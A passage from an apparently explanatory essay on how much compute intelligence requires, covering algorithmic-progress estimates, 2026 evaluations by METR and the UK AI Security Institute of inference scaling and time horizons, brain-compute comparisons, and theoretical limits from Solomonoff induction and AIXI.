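C_old = 10^20 × (C_new / 10^20)^(0.15/0.12)

to match the new one. At 10^26 FLOP the new method saves a factor of about 32, and at 10^32 it saves a factor of 1,000. At 10^20 it saves nothing, so a test at that scale would make it look useless.

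The revised scaling law was another improvement of this kind. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. This advice was wrong partly because the team had worked with small models and left some parameters out of their count. Following it wasted little compute at the scale they tested but more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had reduced the compute needed for the same performance about 3.7-fold by 2023.

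Together these changes account for a 3,360-fold saving, and the two that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic axis. This total differs from the historical estimate by a factor of 6.5. The 2023 figures extrapolate the fitted lines far beyond the experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap between the two. Raising or lowering the difference between the exponents by a quarter changes the totals, but the two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the saving.

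*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion. One version of its statistical model let the exponents change over time, but the fitted rates of change were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.01, so the final version left them out. The experiments seem to be better evidence because they vary the method and the compute separately, which is impossible with a historical record. Ho and colleagues also say they had too little data to test whether savings depend on scale.

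Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, which treats the two as independent. If much of the gain appears only at larger scales, it will slow when compute stops growing, and forecasts that assume better methods will keep cutting the compute needed threefold or sixfold a year on fixed hardware will be too optimistic. Researchers might also discover new methods more slowly, since they need large experiments to recognise an improvement that helps only at scale.

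Measured progress can also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The compute saving from these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

Changes of slope matter even more for the requirement curve. A method that saves a fixed factor of compute shifts a capability curve by the same distance everywhere on a logarithmic axis, so it matters less as the range under discussion grows, while a method with a better exponent saves a larger factor with every order of magnitude. Today's slope is therefore only an upper limit on how steeply the compute needed for lower loss has to rise, and a new design could lower that limit again.

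### Evidence from 2026

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had at what drives recent progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that progress became twice as fast, and it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

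The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that a faster increase in compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though it considers the number very uncertain. These findings concern only the acceleration, and growing compute may still have produced much of the underlying progress.

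The finding is hard to fit into Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model. They assumed that experiments, and therefore compute, limit the discovery of better methods. Horizons then grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons. Based on OpenAI's spending plans at the time, they forecast that AI models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. They stated that their model would fail once AI sped up research enough to matter. If METR is right, AI has begun to do this at one company.

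Readers have to rely on METR's judgement because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the material that METR considered most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The index may also overstate the real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look faster by comparison.

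Infobae reports that METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

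## Compute spent while working on a task

A trained model can also do better by using more compute while working on a task. Most AI tests fix the token budget, so a model may fail because it ran out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how performance changes when the budget is raised. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the results.

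### Raising the token limit

The main experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model worked on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts it was told whether its answers were right, and in the other five it was told only that they had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. When the record of its work passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

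McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their highest limits with scores at the limits that published tests normally use. The last column of the table gives the average gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Highest limit tested | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
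| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the usual limit is already close to the highest one. AISI found that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks and about 22 per cent on mathematics and academic questions, although Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

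Extra tokens barely helped on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and HealthBench offers no such check. The models may also have lacked the medical knowledge, or the AI that graded the answers may not have recognised better ones.

Models often began repeating their answers before they had used all their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt once a model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models got no feedback, this rule ended more than 90 per cent of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of attempts used the whole budget. A flat curve under this procedure therefore doesn't prove that using the tokens differently would also fail.

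AISI had also tested models on hacking, using 71 short puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. Models solved about 8 per cent of the puzzles only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some puzzles took 50 million. From these results, AISI calculated that the leading models' time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

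The horizon grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, so each doubling took about 2.9 times as many tokens. The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to improve. Over the past year of releases, AISI's trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### The fewest tokens that solve a task

AISI's most relevant result for the requirement curve concerns individual tasks. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, it found the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, whichever model made it. It then compared that number with the time a skilled person needs:

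fewest tokens ∝ (human working time)^q, with q between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task ten times as long took between five and ten times as many tokens. If this held over a longer range, a working year of 2,000 hours would take between 200 and 2,000 times the tokens of a single hour. Token use would then grow no faster than task length. But if each doubling of task length counts as one equal step, every step multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2.

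The true minimum for each task may be lower still. But the comparison excludes tasks that no model solved, and if the long ones need far more compute, a graph of all tasks would be steeper. The horizons rise more slowly with tokens than this formula predicts, probably because a horizon requires one model to succeed four times out of five, while the formula uses a single best attempt.

AISI's round figures also suggest a steeper slope. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week of work at billions. With an exponent of one, tokens would grow in proportion to task length, so if an hour of work took 5 million tokens, a 40-hour week would take only 200 million. The round figures may describe ordinary attempts instead of the ones that used the fewest tokens, and AISI said its detailed analysis was still to come.

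Other measurements also differ on the exponent. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, found that tasks that take people ten times as long needed about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) examined 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming puzzles. Token use and failures both rose with the time the five fastest human solvers took, but no single power law fitted all the attempts.

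Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory by hand takes weeks but is easy. Some proofs take an expert only an afternoon, yet most people could not do them however long they had. A task that is long because it has many easy parts should need compute in proportion to its length, which could explain much of AISI's result. AISI says that the variation around its trend is large and that it has tested only software and hacking. A problem that no person could solve has no human time, so this scale cannot show how much compute such a problem would need.

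### What newer models gain

McFadyen and colleagues separated progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it uses to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five in the table and the hacking puzzles). On most of them, the additional tasks tended to be harder. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved clearly on all but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. These are averages, and AISI reports that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

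Much of the progress from one model to the next came from solving tasks that the older model did not reliably solve with any number of tokens tested, not just from solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. It is therefore risky to estimate how much compute a level of ability requires by giving an old model more and more tokens, because the old model may never reach that level, even if a newer one does so with few tokens.

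### One long attempt or many short ones

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on mathematics and programming problems. In this method, a model makes many independent attempts at a problem and a checker picks out a correct answer. They found, as quoted by METR, that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude, often in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Such growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* observes that the straight line usually covers scores from about 20 to 80 per cent.

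If problems differ greatly in difficulty, we would expect the share solved to rise in a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a quarter of the problems have a success rate between 1 and 1/10 per attempt, another quarter between 1/10 and 1/100, and so on down to 1/10,000. Ten attempts solve most of the first quarter, a hundred solve most of the first half, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points. For any single problem, however, the chance of remaining unsolved shrinks by a constant factor with every attempt.

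The success rate also rises with the logarithm of the token budget when a model makes one long attempt. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, attributes this smooth rise to averaging over tasks that need very different numbers of tokens. On any one task, the number a model needs varies little between attempts, so its chance of success climbs steeply around that number. Ten attempts that each stop a tenth of the way through a long task may therefore all fail.

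McFadyen and colleagues compared the two uses of tokens by dividing the same total budget among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
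| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

Scores on HealthBench rose the most with separate attempts, though a longer attempt barely changed them. This is partly because the score counted only the best of the ten answers, which a patient or doctor could not reliably identify. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and nine when they were not.

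Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, which suggests they made better use of a long attempt.

Teams of agents can also make attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model enough budget to run 100 agents on 12 long tasks that a program could score. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Separate agents get many chances at an unusually good result but do poorly on average. A single large team does better on average but gets only one chance, and several small teams combine some of both advantages.

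### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest number grows barely faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model found a family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

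After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the company's chart shows that the model solved the problem only half the time even with the most compute. Repeated attempts can make up for this because mathematicians can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. If attempts are independent, it takes two on average to succeed, and seven give a better than 99 per cent chance.

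The chart is less useful for predicting success on other open problems, because OpenAI had tried a collection of Erdős's problems and drew the curve for this one after the model had solved it. The same limitation applies to ten more proofs that OpenAI published later in the year, on problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

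Information can also replace compute. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, to disprove the conjecture after giving it a small hint.

### How sharply returns diminish

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that spending more on an AI model's attempt at a task soon stops helping. He cites METR's chart of time horizons against the cost of the tokens used. The human line is nearly straight, because hiring a software engineer for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task. Each AI model's line rises at first, then levels off. METR also thinks that, on most tasks today, agents' scores flatten sooner than people's as spending rises.

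Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, accepts that the curves flatten but draws a different conclusion. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, it points out that a model can cost more either because it is doing a longer job or because it is using more compute for the same amount of human work. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to people. In a separate reply to Ord, Redwood found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen across successive leading models when each worked at its own 50 per cent horizon. Among the tasks models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labour than shorter ones. Horizons still doubled about every three months when Redwood capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost.

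The two positions are largely compatible. Ord describes how a single model's curve flattens as it gets more tokens, while Redwood compares a series of models, each of which goes further before its curve flattens. The flattening of one model's curve therefore does not make the requirement curve steep. It would be more worrying if each new model needed much more training to delay the flattening, and Ord argues something close to this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level falls fast.

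### The energy of a week's work

A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours in a 40-hour week. To estimate how much energy an AI would use for the same work, we need the number of tokens the work takes and the energy per token, and both are uncertain.

AISI's task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If tokens rise in proportion to time, a 40-hour week of work would need about 60 million. AISI's round figure is much higher, in the billions, so one billion is a reasonable second case.

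A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and performs two operations with each parameter, needs 200 billion operations per token. At the H100 chip's rated efficiency of about a trillion operations per joule, that takes about 0.2 joules. Real hardware uses more energy than this.

A token count can also greatly overstate the calculation involved, because an agent's input at each step includes the earlier record of its work, which is counted again each time. If the record is 99,000 tokens long and the agent adds 1,000, the count rises by 100,000. But the computer can keep its earlier results in memory and process only the 1,000 new tokens in full. Liu and colleagues, for example, count such stored input in their totals. The table shows the energy for both token counts if every token is processed in full, and if only one in a hundred is.

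| Tokens counted for the week | Every token processed in full | One token in a hundred processed in full |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.3 kWh | 0.03 kWh |
| 1 billion | 56 kWh | 0.6 kWh |

The AI's energy use ranges from about a twenty-fifth of the brain's to 70 times as much. The figures in the right-hand column are too low because they leave out the energy needed to read stored results from memory. If all of a billion tokens needed full processing, the AI would have to use only about three millijoules per token to match the brain. At the efficiency assumed above, that is enough for a model that uses about 1.5 billion parameters at a time.

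The whole human body uses about 100 watts, or 4 kilowatt-hours over the same 40 hours. Both sides of the comparison exclude the energy used in training.

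## What brains show about the curve

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum power needed for human-level intelligence is at most about 20 watts. This upper limit is the only certain point on the requirement curve. Placing the brain on an axis of compute is much harder, because brains do not work by multiplying floating-point numbers.

### How much compute a brain uses

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do every mental task a person can. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals between nerve cells. According to his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, called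 a spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can imitate and scales it up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so this gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Scaling up from more recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith also used the brain's energy budget to set an upper bound, and looked briefly at how fast its parts exchange information. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain, and that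 there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

Carlsmith cautions that these numbers are uncertain. Biologists have had a map of the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. He also estimates how much compute would be enough to match the brain, not the minimum needed, and a better design might need far less.

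Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP per second is more than enough for artificial general intelligence, because simulating neurons takes much more compute than directly running whatever method they carry out. For example, the Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, but a program that imitated it faithfully struggled to keep pace on a 3-gigahertz computer. Rougher imitations played the same games on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer from 2023 could run a mind as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann's, once people know how to build such a mind.

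Two other recent estimates are higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets 9 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second by assuming that every neuron needs thousands of FLOP per step and takes 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second. That step rate is the fastest a neuron can fire, and over a thousand times Carlsmith's average firing rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but says there is no canonical answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) keeps Carlsmith's 10^15. The table also shows the total operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and the operations per joule if the brain uses 20 watts.

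| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in a billion seconds | Trillion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 10^23 | 5 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 10^24 | 50 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 10^25 | 500 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 9 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^27 | about 4,300 to 86,000 |

The figure for an H100 chip is about 1, so the brain could be five times or many thousands of times more efficient. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates the brain's efficiency from spike rates and energy use, without assuming a number of FLOP per spike. Its estimate is 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey it cites are below the low end of that range, but the gap could close within a decade.

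### Learning in a lifetime and over evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's figure to estimate how much compute it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A person reaches peak productivity about a billion seconds after birth, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 10^24 FLOP by then. It also uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours of energy. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times as much compute. At the H100's rated efficiency, that would take 25,000 times as much energy as the brain uses.

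Cotra doubted that 10^24 was a good guide to the compute AI training needs. Babies may be born with useful knowledge, such as a rough idea of what faces look like, which a machine would have to learn. AI models also learned from far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 100 lifetimes of reading at human speed, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Even when she assumed that a human lifetime was the right starting point, her middle estimate was about 1,000 times higher than 10^24.

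If a newborn brain owes much of its ability to evolution, the search that designed it should count as well. Cotra estimated its compute by adding up the work of every nervous system in history. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one was as simple as a tiny roundworm, doing about 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is

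10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

This is 10^17 times the compute of one lifetime's learning. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects later criticisms of Cotra's estimate and alternatives to it. Cotra's total leaves out the environment in which the animals lived and competed. One critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil instead calculated how much computation the sunlight that has reached the Earth could power at the Landauer limit, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt redid this calculation with the efficiency of real brains and bodies and got 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure.

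All of these figures describe a blind search, so we can infer little from them about what an engineer would need. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses a standard result from genetics to illustrate how slow evolution is. A new mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by 3 per cent has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, that takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

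### From chimpanzees to people

To find how steeply the curve rises, we need at least a second point. Chimpanzees can provide one, since their brains have the same basic layout as ours at about a quarter of the size. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If chimpanzee brains are about as dense and active, they have 20 to 30 billion neurons and run on 5 to 7 watts.

Yudkowsky sees this as evidence against the view that each equal gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, yet human brains are four times as large as chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times. Progress didn't slow down either, since the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, to *Homo erectus* took longer than the one from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.

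He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

If every further step as large as the one from chimpanzee to human also required a fourfold increase, Forethought's 11 to 20 orders of magnitude of possible growth in compute would allow 18 to 33 of them. But the factor of four doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and people comes from the design of the brain. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if quadrupling an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner.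 When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky warned against treating the growth of hominid brains as a direct measure of how intelligence rises with brain size.

The two points also don't determine the slope of the requirement curve, because each is only an upper limit on the power needed. The best possible design might match a chimpanzee on a thousandth of a watt but need 15 watts to match a person, which would make the curve far steeper than a line through the two points. The curve could also be flatter, if a good enough design could match a person on the 5 watts a chimpanzee's brain uses.

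Some critics think the gain came mainly from a change in what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzee brains evolved for a chimpanzee's life, and technology may not be very demanding for a brain adapted to it. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play superhuman chess. Christiano thinks it conceivable that a mind as clever as a crow, but designed for science, would beat people at it. If so, much of our advantage over chimpanzees came from adapting the brain to a new task, and a larger brain would not bring the same gain again.

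Others attribute most of the leap to language and culture. No one person discovered electricity, nuclear physics and rocketry. Humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. Once a species can accumulate knowledge, it can't gain that ability a second time, so the leap may have been a one-off. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees who could share everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra. He accepts that humans crossed important thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them. For example, people cannot copy skills from one mind to another, as machines could.

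The critics are right that the Moon landing overstates what one brain can do. An engineer's brain runs on 20 watts, but it uses knowledge that billions of earlier brains worked out. If about 100 billion people have ever lived and each brain used 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, building up human culture took at most about 10^35 FLOP. That is 10^11 times the compute of one lifetime, but a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution.

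### Other animals and differences between people

Adding more species doesn't produce a clear slope either. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, mostly in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The long-finned pilot whale has almost twice as many neurons as we do in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain most closely linked to reasoning. Neither animal is more intelligent than humans by any common measure.

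The AI researcher Jacob Cannell gets a tidier result by combining brain size with time spent learning. He estimates that a roundworm's brain performs about 10^11 operations in a lifetime, a honey bee's 10^17, a cat's 2 × 10^21, a raven's 2 × 10^22 and a human's 10^25. This order matches how most people would rank the animals' intelligence, but it doesn't show how much ability increases with each tenfold increase in operations.

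Yudkowsky reports a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ in humans. That means brain size accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ, and people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average tend to score about 4.5 points higher. If a standard deviation is about 10 per cent of average brain size, and each further 10 per cent increase added 4.5 points, doubling the brain would add about 33 points.

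The link between brain size and test scores is a poor basis for extrapolation. Good food and freedom from parasites in childhood might both enlarge the brain and raise test scores, without one causing the other. Differences in design also seem to matter more than size. Von Neumann did many times the scientific work of an average person with a brain that, as far as anyone knows, was less than twice as large. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

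### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

Cannell also argues that the brain's hardware leaves little room for improvement, because he estimates that it uses at most about ten times the minimum energy that a conventional computer of its size could use. He counts 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second. He assumes that the larger synapses are about as precise as 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 different values. At the brain's low voltage, each multiplication needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach this precision despite random noise, which takes about 10^-15 joules. The whole brain would therefore need 0.1 to 1 watt for calculation.

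The brain also uses energy to move signals. Cannell estimates that it has about a million kilometres of wiring, carrying around 10 bits a second. At 10^-19 joules to move one bit one nanometre, this takes another watt. The two minimums total at most two watts, compared with the 10 to 20 that the brain uses. If he is right, AI hardware will have used up most of its possible gains in energy efficiency by the time it matches the brain, and AI progress will be slower after that. He still expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by the early 2030s.

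Critics dispute Cannell's minimum energy figures. A 100-metre network cable carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's figure. Byrnes objects to any claim that the brain is near the Landauer limit. A typical spike in the cortex releases enough energy to erase at least ten billion bits at that limit, and he doubts that the brain does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work for each spike. Carrying a spike along a nerve fibre erases no bits. Cannell's 10^-15 joules per multiplication is about 300,000 times the Landauer limit, so his case depends on the brain needing multiplications of that kind.

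Even if Cannell's figures are right, efficiency per operation is weak evidence that a brain uses its operations well. A person who takes 30 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers uses about 600 joules, while an H100 needs about a trillionth of a joule for the multiplication alone. Cannell accepts that the brain is bad at this, but his claim covers abilities that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and not the methods of reasoning that people learn. As evidence that the brain's circuits are efficient too, he points out that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. His critics reply that brains and artificial networks could be similar and both be far less efficient than some other design. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so a brain can't use a method that needs thousands of steps in a row to make a quick decision. A computer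 could, and such a method might need far fewer operations than the brain's.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about memory. Cannell thinks a model the size of a brain would fill the memory of about 1,000 graphics chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at once on about a kilowatt each. Byrnes thinks an adult's knowledge would fit in far less space, because many synapses may hold the same information. He first estimated 10 gigabytes, then raised his limit to about 100 after a reader reminded him of a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books.

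Machines can also make up for inefficient hardware by using more power. The brain has to share the roughly 100 watts that the human body runs on, but a company can buy as much electricity as it can pay for. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would use $2 of electricity an hour. The New Carlisle data centre's computing hardware can draw as much power as 52 million brains. Even if that hardware were 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, it could run 52,000 minds at human speed, or use the same power for fewer, larger ones.

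## What mathematics proves about the cost of intelligence

Brains and existing machines give only upper limits on the resources each level of intelligence needs. Lower limits need mathematical proof, and mathematicians have proved them for an ideal mind, for predictors in general and for some specially constructed problems. They have proved very little about the tasks people care about.

### The best possible predictor

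In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out the best way to predict the future from data if compute is free. Suppose we have seen a string of zeros and ones, x, and want to predict the next digit. Solomonoff imagined a computer that runs a program chosen by coin flips, so that any particular program of length L bits has a chance of 2^−L. The probability of x is then the chance that the program's output begins with x:

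M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), added up over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next digit, we compare the two ways in which the string could continue:

probability of a 1 = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose only two programs fit the digits so far. One is 20 bits long and prints a 1 next, and the other is 30 bits long and prints a 0. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the method predicts a 1 with 99.9 per cent probability. If a 0 appears, the shorter program drops out of the sum.

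According to Özkural, if a program of H bits can describe the source of the digits, this method's expected squared errors are guaranteed to add up to at most about 0.35 × H, however long the string grows. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected squared error averages at most about 0.00035 over a million predictions.

No computer can carry out this method exactly, because calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print a matching string. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print something on the next step or never print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every program. Running more programs for longer brings the estimate closer to M(x), but gives no way to calculate how close it is.

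### AIXI and its computable version

Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to Solomonoff's method in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). His agent, AIXI, treats every program that fits its past observations as a possible description of the world. A plan states what to do after each thing that might happen, and AIXI gives each plan a value:

value of a plan = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (reward the plan would earn if q were the world), added up over all programs q that fit the past

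AIXI takes the first action of the highest-value plan, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted a different result, and recalculates. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because an action that reveals which program is right has a high value whenever that knowledge would bring more reward later.

The Legg–Hutter score is an agent's weighted average performance over all environments. AIXI has the maximum score by definition, although other agents can beat it in particular environments. Agents that run on real computers can get closer to this maximum with more compute, but the compute they need grows without limit as they approach it, and no finite amount reaches it.

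Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, called AIXItl. It considers only candidate agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per decision. Before it starts, it searches for proofs that a candidate never overstates the reward it will earn. At each decision it runs every candidate that has such a proof and does what the one with the highest promise recommends. There are about 2^l programs to run, so each decision takes about

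t × 2^l steps

With a million steps per program and a limit of 40 bits, a decision takes about 10^18 steps, or roughly a second on one of the fastest supercomputers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so ten times the compute adds only about 3.3 bits. Increasing compute by 20 orders of magnitude adds about 66 bits. Even the 32 orders of magnitude that Forethought gets by including software gains would add only about 106 bits, or 13 typed characters.

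AIXItl tests every program without using any knowledge of which ones are promising. If every method worked this way, the sun's entire energy output would add very little to what a mind could do. Training a language model takes far less computation because each step shows in which direction to change the parameters. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a program of about eight trillion bits, yet developers can find good values for them with around 10^26 operations. The formula t × 2^l is therefore a very loose upper limit on what intelligence requires. Program length is also a poor measure of ability, since an extra bit may add a great deal or nothing.

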